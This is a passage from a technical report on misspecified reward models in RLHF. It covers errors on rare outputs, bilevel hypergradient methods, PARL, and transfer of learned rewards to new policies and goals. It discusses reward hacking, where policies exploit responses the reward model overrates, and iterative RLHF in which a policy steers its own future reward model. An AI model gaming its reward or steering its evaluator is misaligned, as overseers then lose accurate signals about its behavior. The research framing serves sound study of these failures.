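Shang and colleagues also weighted the comparisons by how likely the initial policy was to produce the responses, since errors on improbable responses should be harmless. This didn't consistently help. Accuracy measured on a public benchmark instead of the training prompts predicted the results much worse. Discounting errors that should in theory be harmless therefore leaves most of the differences between reward models unexplained, so these results only weakly support the idea that such errors are the main reason accuracy predicts behavior poorly.

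### How long an error on a rare output stays benign

The claim that errors on improbable outputs are benign has a precise form. Let $\mathcal Z$ be the set of outputs that the reward model misjudges, and $\Delta$ its largest error on them. Shang and colleagues prove that until time $T$, the policy stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of the one that the true reward would give, provided that

$$\pi_0(\mathcal Z) \;\le\; \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

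Here $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector, and the distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of outputs.

The allowed probability shrinks exponentially with training time. With $B = 1$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the misjudged outputs can have a combined initial probability of at most about 2 in a million at $T = 1$, and about 1 in 10 billion at $T = 2$. Yet little training happens in one unit of time. In the example with the mediocre output, the fastest-growing logit initially grows by only 0.4 per unit.

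The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and rare outputs gain probability so slowly that errors on them probably stay benign for much longer than it guarantees. But they don't stay benign forever, because the upper bound on the time a policy takes to reach the best output depends only on the scores it trains on. If a bad output scores highest and all the others score equally low, the policy reaches the bad output in time at most proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is now that output's initial probability.

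Whether a reward error changes behavior can depend on the optimizer. Suppose the reference policy gives a response with a true reward of −1 once in a million samples, and the reward model scores that response at 1. All other responses have a true reward of 0 and are scored correctly. The reward model's average error on the reference policy's responses is then 0.000002. Best-of-16 returns the bad response about once in 60,000 prompts, while the exact KL-penalized policy returns it 2% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) makes the general point that low training error does not guarantee low regret. An average error of $\varepsilon$ allows an error as large as $\varepsilon/p$ on a response with probability $p$.

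### Errors among the highest-scored outputs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out where errors cost most under a KL penalty. They measure true reward as a percentile among the reference policy's responses, so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also assume that the reward model only rearranges the scores, giving a response with true reward $u$ the score $f(u)$, without changing how the scores are distributed. The distance from the reference policy is then the same for every $f$, and the average true reward is

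$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(s)\,e^{s/\beta}\,ds}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $f^{-1}(s)$ is the true reward of a response with score $s$. The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. The formula yields these averages when a reward model reverses the order of the best tenth of responses, or of all the others:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Correct ranking | Best 10% reversed | Other 90% reversed |
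|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Under strong optimization, a reward model that ranks the best tenth of responses correctly but reverses the other 90% does almost as well as a perfect one. This is the best evidence for the objection so far. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy among the best responses is what matters, but the table supports this only for a $\beta$ of about 0.03 or less. With a stronger penalty, reversing the other 90% does more damage. The reversed responses also never score above the best tenth here. Moving a terrible response to the top is a different and worse mistake, so the true quality of whatever scores highest is what matters.

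Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve reward models in this region. Their reward models are rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two responses and added criteria that told them apart. Some rubrics used a pair from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and others a pair from a better one (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Policies trained on the rubrics then competed against Qwen3-8B:

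| Rubric | General prompts | LMArena | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not refined | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because both use one pair. The better pair raised the win rate on all four sets of prompts, though by only 0.3 points on LMArena. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the contests, which removes disagreement between rubric writer and judge but doesn't show how people would judge. The better pair also raised the score on a health benchmark built on experts' criteria, from 0.29 to 0.32.

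### Choosing or weighting the data

The objection weakens the argument that misspecified reward models should be trained for the behavior they produce, since a reward model can be badly wrong in places that hardly affect the policy. But the same results give developers a reason to concentrate on the errors that do affect it, which they can do within two-stage training. For example, Zhang and colleagues improved policies by choosing better responses to compare, without adjusting a rubric to the policy it produced.

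With an ordinary reward model, the developer could collect comparisons of high-scoring responses or give existing ones more weight:

$$L_w(\phi) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

where $w_i$ is larger for pairs that the optimizer is likely to return. In the first section's example with pages, a weight of 9 on the rarer kind of comparison has the same effect as dividing the comparisons equally.

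Weighting comparisons unequally makes the estimate noisier. If 100 of 10,000 comparisons get a weight of 100 and the rest a weight of 1, the estimate is about as noisy as one from 390 equally weighted comparisons. Weights also can't help with responses that nobody compared, such as the one-in-a-million response above. Those call for new comparisons of the trained policy's outputs. High-scoring responses from a stronger model are easier to get, but Zhang and colleagues warn that an ordinary reward model may learn the superficial features of those responses, so they used rubrics.

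Some errors also remain under any weighting by quality. Shi and colleagues give an example with two good responses and a bad one. When the weights treat the good responses alike, two-stage training reaches a value of 0.67, compared with 0.89 for integrated training. Weighted likelihood also reaches 0.89 if the developer drops every comparison that involves one of the good responses, but the quality of the responses gives no reason to do that.

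## Experiments that trained rewards for the behavior they induce

Researchers have rarely trained a reward model by judging the policy it induces. This requires training a new policy after each change to the reward and working out how the next change would alter that policy. To support this integrated training, an experiment should compare it with two-stage training using the same number of labels and the same computing power, vary how misspecified the reward model is, and measure true reward. None of the experiments below does all three. Some show large gains, but these may come from extra information or the limits of the optimizer.

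### The hypergradient

Bilevel optimization nests one problem inside another. Here the outer problem sets the reward parameters $\phi$, and the inner problem trains the policy parameters $\theta$ on that reward:

$$\max_\phi\; G\big(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_\theta J(\theta,\phi)$$

$J$ is the learned reward that the policy earns, minus any penalty, and $G$ scores the resulting policy. In integrated training, $G$ is the true value $V^*$. Each outer step trains a policy on the current reward and scores its outputs. The algorithm then calculates how a small change in $\phi$ would change the trained policy, and adjusts $\phi$ in the direction that raises the score.

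The calculation relies on the fact that the gradient of $J$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero at the inner solution and must stay zero when $\phi$ changes. Differentiating that condition shows how $\theta^*$ moves, and the chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

$$\frac{dG}{d\phi} = \nabla_\phi G - \nabla^2_{\phi\theta}J\,\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta G$$

The first term is the direct effect of the reward parameters on the score, with the policy held fixed. It is zero in integrated training, because $V^*$ depends only on the policy. In the second term, $\nabla_\theta G$ is an ordinary policy gradient, but estimating it requires judgments of the policy's own outputs. Multiplying the mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}J$ by a vector takes only about one extra differentiation. As in decision-focused learning, the inverse requires the most computation. For a policy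 with a billion parameters, the matrix to be inverted has $10^{18}$ entries, which would fill two million terabytes at two bytes each. An algorithm can avoid storing it by solving a system of equations step by step, but it has to solve the system again after every round of policy training.

The inverse disappears if the optimal policy has a known formula. The exact KL-penalized policy has one, so the hypergradient of its average true reward is a covariance:

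$$\frac{d}{d\phi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*] = \frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(r^*(y),\,\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\big)$$

In the earlier example, responses have lengths of 0 to 3 and true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and −1, and maximum likelihood gives length a weight of about 0.225. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy returns the longest response 74% of the time, and its average true reward is −0.25. Length and true reward have a covariance of −0.59 among its outputs, so the hypergradient is −5.9 and the weight should fall. The covariance reaches zero at a weight of 0.029, where the average true reward is 0.84.

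A developer could get exactly the same policy as integrated training by keeping the likelihood estimate and raising $\beta$ to 0.78. So if an experiment doesn't tune the penalty for its two-stage baseline, a gain attributed to the hypergradient may be one that changing the penalty alone would have produced.

### Approximations in use

The simplest approximation is to stop the inner training early. The algorithm in *PARL* takes $K$ policy-gradient steps and uses the resulting policy in place of the optimal one. The error shrinks geometrically as $K$ grows, but the proof of this assumes a single best policy and exact gradients. Other algorithms replace the inner problem with a penalty for falling short of its optimum. This avoids second derivatives but only approximates the outer gradient.

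*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) extends the idea behind the covariance formula to sequential problems. Its method needs no second derivatives, and its sample requirement grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ in the target accuracy $\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^3$ for the best earlier method. The hypergradient has a bias that depends on how closely the policy class approximates the exact solution. A neural policy never matches that solution perfectly, so the reward update will be somewhat wrong even with unlimited samples.

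Developers deploy the policy their training run returns, not the exact solution. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) defines the outer objective on that returned policy. During training, its method replaces each reward with a biased coin flip that has the same average. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes 2 with probability 62.5% and −2 otherwise. The reward parameters then affect training only through the odds of the coins, so the outer update can make the flips that came before good policies more likely without differentiating through the training run. This method is the closest match to this report's definition of the induced policy, but the number of samples it requires grows steeply. With the same accuracy target $\epsilon$ for both levels, it grows like $1/\epsilon^8$, so halving $\epsilon$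 takes 256 times as many samples.

Reward errors that leave behavior unchanged can still bias a hypergradient. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, an outer agent alters the environment in which an inner agent learns, and infers the inner agent's reward from its behavior. Potential-based shaping doesn't change that behavior, but it shifts the inferred value of each state, which biases the outer agent's gradient. Combining estimates from sufficiently varied environments removes the bias if the reward is linear. Language models don't have this particular problem, because the reward parameters don't change how tokens form a response.

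### When the designer knows the objective

Experiments with a known objective came first. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis separated the designer's reward from the reward that the agent optimizes. They looked for the agent's reward that leads to the best results for the designer:

$$R^{\dagger} = \arg\max_R\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{designer's return} \mid \text{the agent optimizes } R\big]$$

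Sorg, Singh and Lewis showed in simulations that agents with limited computation can do better with a reward other than the designer's own, although an agent without limits does best with the designer's. Suppose food lies five steps down a corridor and the agent can plan only two steps ahead. If it is rewarded only for reaching the food, every first move looks equally good. A bonus of 1 for each step toward the food and a penalty of 1 for each step away lead the agent straight there. This is potential-based shaping, so it wouldn't change the best policy of an agent that could plan the whole route.

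In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, also from 2010, the same three researchers improved the agent's reward by gradient ascent while the agent was acting, an early method related to the hypergradient methods above. Both works directly optimize the behavior that a reward induces and measure the designer's reward. But as with the slow optimizers in the previous section, the gains don't depend on misspecification, since the designer's true reward was available and the agent still did better with a different one. Neither work compares integrated training with a reward model fitted to labels.

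*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023), by Dhawal Gupta, Yash Chandak and colleagues, focuses more on misspecification. A designer supplies the task's primary reward and a heuristic bonus, which may help or mislead. The method solves two nested problems: the inner one trains a policy on a blend of the reward and the bonus, and the outer one adjusts the blend to increase the primary reward that the policy earns. Gupta and colleagues tested good and bad bonuses on tasks ranging from small problems to high-dimensional control, and found that the method performed well even when the bonus was badly specified. Simply adding a misleading bonus to the primary reward could teach the wrong behavior, and potential-based shaping often impaired learning.

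That comes close to varying misspecification and measuring true reward in one experiment. However, the outer problem had access to the primary reward throughout, which a developer with only human comparisons doesn't have.

### PARL's gains on robot tasks

PARL works from comparisons, so it can't use true reward as its outer objective. It instead maximizes the likelihood of comparisons between trajectories from the induced policy:

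$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\tau'\sim\pi[r_\phi]}\big[\log P_\phi(\text{observed preference between } \tau \text{ and } \tau')\big]$$

where a trajectory $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions. The first term of its hypergradient is the ordinary likelihood gradient on current data. The second takes into account that a change in the reward would change which trajectories people compare.

This second term can make PARL's objective favor a reward that leads to worse behavior, even when the reward class contains the true reward. Suppose a policy chooses between two trajectories with true rewards of 5 and 0, the reference policy produces them equally often, and $\beta = 5$. The correct reward gap of 5 leads to the better trajectory 73% of the time and an average true reward of 3.66. A gap of about 3.1 has a higher likelihood (an average loss of 0.407 per comparison instead of 0.436), but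 its policy earns only 3.25. The objective favors a policy that produces the bad trajectory more often because a comparison between a good and a bad trajectory is easy to predict, while a preference between two copies of the same trajectory is impossible to predict. Refitting by ordinary likelihood on fresh comparisons would recover the correct gap of 5.

PARL still performed well in its experiments. The main comparison used a simulated walking robot and a simulated arm that opened a door or pressed a button. Artificial teachers compared trajectories using a known true reward, with some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes. The baselines were PEBBLE, which alternates between training the policy and refitting the reward, and PEBBLE with SURF, which adds unlabeled data and altered copies of existing data. Averaged over five seeds, PARL came close to the return of a policy trained on the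 true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than the baselines.

Fresher data is an unlikely explanation, because PEBBLE also collects comparisons from its current policy. The second term of the hypergradient is the obvious candidate, but *PARL* has no experiment that removes only this term. The runs used first-order approximations, so it isn't clear how closely the updates followed the full formula. *PARL* also limited SURF's data augmentation and acknowledges that more of it could significantly improve that baseline.

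PARL met part of the standard above by measuring true reward and comparing its method with one that alternates the two stages. It used the same hyperparameters for all methods, but didn't match the computing power used for the hypergradient or vary the size of the reward model. It also evaluated the policy that had learned alongside the reward, not a new policy trained on the finished reward. The 63% result is a good reason to run a better-controlled test, but provides little evidence of what misspecification contributed.

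### Demonstrations as a test of behavior

A developer can also judge the induced policy by whether it would produce what people have already written. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, choose the reward parameters by

$$\max_\phi\; w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log \pi[r_\phi](y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(y_w)-r_\phi(y_l)\big)\big]$$

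where $\mathcal D$ is a set of human demonstrations and $w_1$ sets their weight. The second part is the usual likelihood of comparisons. The first part is high when the policy that the reward induces would have been likely to produce the demonstrations.

If $w_1 = 0$, as Li and colleagues point out, the problem splits into ordinary two-stage training. The comparisons say nothing about the policy, so nothing is lost by fitting the reward first. All of the method's attention to behavior comes through the demonstrations. With the exact KL-penalized policy, they push the reward parameters in the direction

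$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal D}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi[r_\phi]}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)]\Big)$$

This raises the scores of demonstrated responses and lowers the scores of whatever the policy currently produces. If the policy has found a response that the reward model overrates, that response's score falls without anyone labeling it. But the score also falls for a response that is better than any demonstration, so the method can hold a policy back once it writes better than the people it learned from.

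Li and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones by large margins on language models and simulated robots, especially when one kind of data was scarce or poor. But scarcity increases estimation error without making the reward class less adequate. The joint method also trains the reward model on demonstrations, which standard RLHF uses only to train the reference policy. A two-stage method could do something similar by adding comparisons in which each demonstration is preferred to an output of the current policy. Without that baseline, the benefit of joint training is hard to separate from the benefit of using demonstrations twice.

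### Policies that steer the reward model

In iterative RLHF, developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's outputs, so the policy influences its own future reward. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyze that influence by reversing PARL's order. The policy becomes the outer problem and the reward model, which developers still fit in the ordinary way, becomes the inner one. A policy that accounts for retraining then maximizes

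$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\, \mathrm{IF}(x,y)\big\rangle$$

$\mathrm{IF}(x,y)$ is the influence function from the statistical theory, but for the reward model's parameters instead of a decision. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction of parameter change that most increases the average score of the policy's outputs. Their product is the effect of producing $y$ on the policy's later scores.

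Standard iterative RLHF ignores this steering term. Gauthier and colleagues argue that it can then suffer "alignment collapse". The policy moves toward responses that the reward model overrates, and by the time retraining has corrected their scores, the policy has moved on to other overrated responses. Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an approximate steering term to the policy's objective. If the reward model learns from direct scores, the practical version is

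$$r_\phi(x,y) - \gamma\,\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. It lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones.

The exact steering term doesn't always do this. It helps the policy earn more learned reward after retraining, whether or not the policy's responses merit it. If correcting an overrated response raises the scores of the policy's other outputs, the exact term encourages the overrated response. The practical version replaces $\bar g$ with the response's own gradient, which guarantees that the correction points toward the true reward. FPO may therefore succeed partly because the approximation corrects reward errors more reliably than the exact term.

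The practical version also contains the true reward, which makes the first experiments much less impressive. In one, the policy picks a point in 50 dimensions, only three of which matter, and a linear reward model is fitted to a true reward with a single peak. Standard RLHF drifted into the irrelevant dimensions, while FPO ended near the peak. But with the settings used, the corrected score at the peak is 1.2 times the true reward minus 0.2 times the learned one. FPO was therefore optimizing something very close to the true reward, while standard RLHF got information about that reward only from the points it visited.

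For cases where nobody knows $r^*$, Gauthier and colleagues propose a lookahead version that compares two successive reward models. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the response was probably overrated. They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with a billion parameters and the largest system in the 2026 work covered here. The reward model started from a pretrained network, and only its last layer, with about 770 parameters, kept learning. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short responses, then trained on the one with the highest corrected score. A separate language model judged the final policies' answers to 817 questions designed to test truthfulness:

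| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences vs. standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Lookahead FPO vs. standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |
| FPO with true preferences vs. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 66% |

The first row compares methods that used different numbers of labels. FPO with true preferences used judgments of all eight responses to each prompt, about 4,000 in total, while the standard method used 500. Lookahead FPO also used 500, and its advantage is much smaller. The reported one-sided $p$-value for that advantage is 0.029, or about 0.057 two-sided. It accounts only for variation between questions, not between training runs, because each method was trained once.

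These win rates also don't measure the true reward. During training, a frozen copy of the same language model stood in for human preferences by favoring responses to which it assigned higher probability, whereas the final judge assessed truthfulness. FPO may have made the policy more truthful, but the table doesn't show that it did so by following the training preferences more closely.

Gauthier and colleagues come closer to testing misspecification in a ten-dimensional problem with a known true reward. When the reward model had two hidden layers of 32 units, standard iterative RLHF stayed far from the best policy. With 256 units per layer, the collapse largely disappeared. Keeping all past training data also brought the small model's policy close to the optimum, although expanding its memory from 1 to 500 examples didn't reliably help. Across five seeds, using a larger reward model or keeping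 all past data could achieve much of what FPO does, without a steering term. But the researchers varied the reward model's size only for standard RLHF, so they didn't test whether FPO's advantage grows with misspecification.

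## Experiments that changed the policy, the optimizer or the goal afterwards

Integrated training fits a reward model to one optimizer and one decision class, so it gives no assurance that the reward will still work if a developer later trains a different language model on it, optimizes for longer or changes the goal. A two-stage reward model may carry over better, because developers fit it to comparisons between many responses, including some that the final policy would never return. The experiments below partly support this objection to integrated training. A model trained for its decisions failed badly under new goals in one task, but did much better than a likelihood-trained model in another. Rewards fitted by likelihood also often fail on new policies. None of the experiments trained a new language model on a reward model from integrated training, so the evidence for RLHF is indirect.

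### New agents trained on a frozen reward

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a reward learned alongside one agent can train another. The researchers repeatedly had a simulated judge compare short clips of the original agent's behavior, refitted the reward model, and trained the agent further. They then froze the reward and trained new agents on it from random starting weights.

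The main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forward and loses reward for large control signals. Every reward-learning run used 2,000 comparisons, but McKinney and colleagues varied how much the original agent practiced between them, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each amount of practice, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each finished reward, 50 in total. More practice raised the original agent's true reward but lowered that of the new agents.

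McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips used in the comparisons explain this. With 8 million steps of practice, nearly all the clips showed good running, while with 1 million they covered bad, middling and good behavior more evenly. A new agent starts out moving at random, so a reward fitted mostly to good running may guide it poorly. However, extra practice didn't noticeably hurt new agents in a small grid world.

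In another grid world, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. When the researchers used a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents rarely visited the other room, so there was little data to constrain the scores there, and a single network could give a state in that room a very high score by accident. Five networks seldom make the same error, so averaging lowers these scores. Averaging barely changed the original agents' performance, so testing only those agents would not have revealed the difference.

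This is only an analogy for integrated training, because McKinney and colleagues fitted their rewards by likelihood. Misspecification probably didn't cause the failure either. The true reward in HalfCheetah is nearly linear in the reward model's inputs, the simulated judge followed the Bradley-Terry model, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units should be able to represent such a reward closely. So even a nearly correct reward class doesn't guarantee that a reward works for new agents. Integrated training could be more exposed to the same problem, since nothing pushes it to correct an error that the original policy never encounters. PARL doesn't settle this, because it evaluated the policy that had learned alongside the reward.

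The failure matters only if someone reuses the reward. McKinney and colleagues note that a developer satisfied with the original agent can keep it and discard the reward, but they would call that policy learning rather than reward learning.

### Longer training on a repaired reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ran the same kind of test with better results in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method uses preferences to learn a correction to a human-written reward function. In each round, a simulated judge compares the behavior of a policy trained on the current reward with the behavior of a reference policy. They then fit the correction by likelihood, with extra terms that discourage changes except where the written reward overrates bad behavior.

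The researchers used the repaired rewards to train new policies, with new random seeds, in three simulated tasks: controlling highway traffic, setting pandemic restrictions and dosing insulin. The policies were again close to the best achievable in all three. When the researchers kept training for more steps than they had used during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. They therefore advise training any new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

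It isn't clear why these rewards worked better than the ones for HalfCheetah. Comparisons with a reference policy keep providing the reward model with data on behavior that the trained policy has abandoned, which fits McKinney and colleagues' explanation. But the written reward also gave sensible scores where there were no comparisons. The tests used only three seeds.

The insulin result matters more to the objection because only the strength of the optimizer changed. The reward, algorithm and task stayed the same, yet the reward was good at first and then bad. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could see the decline because they had the true reward. A developer without it would need new judgments to notice the decline.

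### New goals for a model trained for its decisions

The closest test of the objection is *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023), from Finale Doshi-Velez's group at Harvard. It studies dynamics models, which predict how a patient or another system responds to actions. The roles differ from those in RLHF because the reward is known and the algorithm learns the dynamics model, but the study compares the same two training methods, likelihood and decision-focused training.

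The goal can change after training. One doctor may care mostly about shrinking a tumor and another mostly about avoiding side effects. Sharma and colleagues write the possible goals as mixtures of two rewards:

$$R_w = w\,R_1 + (1-w)\,R_2$$

A decision-focused model is trained for one value of $w$ but must then be used for others. This is difficult because of non-identifiability, meaning that many different models lead to equally good policies under the training goal and the training objective does not favor any one of them. The study's first version, *Robust Decision-Focused Learning for Reward Transfer* (2023), gives an example of two models that both earned 51 under the training goal but about 15 and about 40 under another goal.

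The first version also reports how three kinds of model did under the training goal and on average over a range of goals. Higher is better, and each task has its own scale:

| Task | Goal | Likelihood | Decision-focused | Robust decision-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Training | 50.0 | 51.0 | 50.0 |
| Navigation | Range | 224.8 | −11.0 | 225.2 |
| Cancer treatment | Training | −12.2 | 12.4 | 11.0 |
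| Cancer treatment | Range | −11.7 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| Mountain car | Training | −140.5 | −144.8 | −140.6 |
| Mountain car | Range | −155.4 | −158.3 | −144.0 |

In the navigation task, an agent steps right or up. A step right moves it 1.5 units and a step up moves it 5, but the model can have only one step length for both. The training goal depends only on how far right the agent is, so decision-focused training learns a step length of 1.5. The other goals also reward height up to 13 and impose a penalty of about 200 beyond it. From a height of 10, the decision-focused model predicts that a step up will take the agent to 11.5, which is within the limit. The agent takes the step, reaches 15 and incurs the penalty. The likelihood model has a step length of 3.25, the average of the true lengths. It predicts a height of 13.25, which is over the limit, so the agent steps right.

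Here decision-focused training gained one point under the training goal and lost about 236 on average over the range. In the cancer simulator, by contrast, the likelihood model led to poor treatment under every goal, and the decision-focused model was far better even after the goal changed. In the mountain car task, where a weak car has to get up a hill, the decision-focused model did slightly worse than the likelihood model even under the goal it was trained for. Exact integrated training can't do worse under that goal, so the optimization probably stopped at a poor local solution.

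Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that decision-focused learning generalizes better to unseen tasks. That needn't contradict the navigation result, because a model can do well on new problems that resemble the training problems and still fail when a new goal makes a previously irrelevant error matter.

### Training for a range of goals

Sharma and colleagues' remedy, robust decision-focused learning, uses non-identifiability to its advantage. Among the models that do well enough under the training goal, it picks the one that does best on average over the goals that may come up:

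$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\big[J_w(\theta)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\bar w}(\theta) \ge c$$

Here $J_w(\theta)$ is the true return, under goal $w$, of the policy planned for $w$ with model $\theta$. $P$ is the range of expected goals, $\bar w$ is the training goal, and $c$ is the lowest acceptable return under $\bar w$. The user only has to specify the range, and the algorithm weights all goals in it equally.

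The remedy worked in all three tasks in the table, and it scored at most 1.4 points lower than ordinary decision-focused training under the training goal. The later version of the study also reports tumor shrinkage in the cancer simulator. For patients who can tolerate only four to six doses, the robust model's treatment plans shrank tumors by about 35%, and the decision-focused model's plans shrank them by 20%. For patients who tolerate many doses, both models' plans shrank tumors by about 50%.

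The robust model still predicted poorly. Its typical error for the next drug concentration was 1.70, compared with 0.14 for the likelihood model and 3.94 for the decision-focused one. It overestimated concentration late in treatment, which made the planner hold back the drug when side effects counted for more. This error helps the planner but would mislead a doctor who used the model to learn how the drug behaves. A reward model trained for behavior could likewise mislead someone who reads its scores as estimates of quality.

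Sharma and colleagues also prove bounds on how far each model's estimates of future reward can fall below the best achievable values. The bound for an ordinary decision-focused model is too loose to be useful when the goal changes. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it allows a shortfall of 90, although no policy can earn more than 10. The bound for the robust model loosens as the training error for the new goal grows.

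A developer could adapt the remedy to reward models by training for a range of optimizers $o$ instead of goals:

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{o\sim P}\big[V^*_o\big(\pi_o[r_\phi]\big)\big]$$

But a compromise may be poor everywhere if the class of reward models is too small. In the earlier example with response lengths, giving best-of-2 and best-of-16 equal weight yields an average true reward of 0.31, while a separate reward model for each would average 0.49. The remedy also requires true returns. Sharma and colleagues got these from a simulator for every goal, but a developer would have to collect judgments of outputs from every optimizer in the range.

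### New language models

For a language model, the best reward model can depend on what the policy already does. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this through reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses that the policy is likely to produce. If the policy's usual responses all score about the same, policy gradient has almost nothing to work with. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

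$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\, r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. Accuracy doesn't help, because it depends only on the order of the scores and not on the distances between them.

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models and used another public reward model as the true reward. They built one reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave nearly equal scores, with a variance of 0.11. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models, including one with a variance of 0.63 that ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance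 and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, and the one built to give nearly equal scores lowers the second correlation. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising earlier when the policy was trained on learned rewards than when it was trained on the true reward, and could fall.

Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward, so a good reward model for one language model can be a bad one for another. Suppose a reward model scores one excellent response 1 and everything else 0. A language model that already produces this response 20% of the time has a variance of 0.16 and learns quickly. If a second model produces it once in a million samples, the variance is about 0.000001 and, other things being equal, the minimum time is about 54 times as long. Integrated training for the first model could well produce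 such a reward, since that model would quickly learn to give the excellent response. The second model might be able to learn other excellent responses easily, but the reward model would score them 0.

Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models with several Pythia and Llama language models and confirmed that the best reward model depends on the policy, since none was best for every language model. One reward model had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. None of the four came from integrated training, so ordinary reward models have the problem too.

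### From best-of-N to reinforcement learning

The choice of optimizer can also change which reward model is best. Under best-of-N sampling, only the ranking of responses matters, so low reward variance does no harm and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-N sampling with reinforcement learning on a larger scale. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them a reward model must pick the one good response out of four.

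One study used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The study then trained the same language model by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, as long as they suited the policy.

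Results depended much more on lineage, meaning whether the reward model and the policy were built from the same language model. When Malik and colleagues trained the Tulu 3 policy with reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, results dropped sharply, and some of those with the best benchmark scores didn't improve the policy at all. This happened even though Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct start from the same pretrained model and differ only in later training. A weaker KL penalty didn't close this gap. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the prompts used for PPO.

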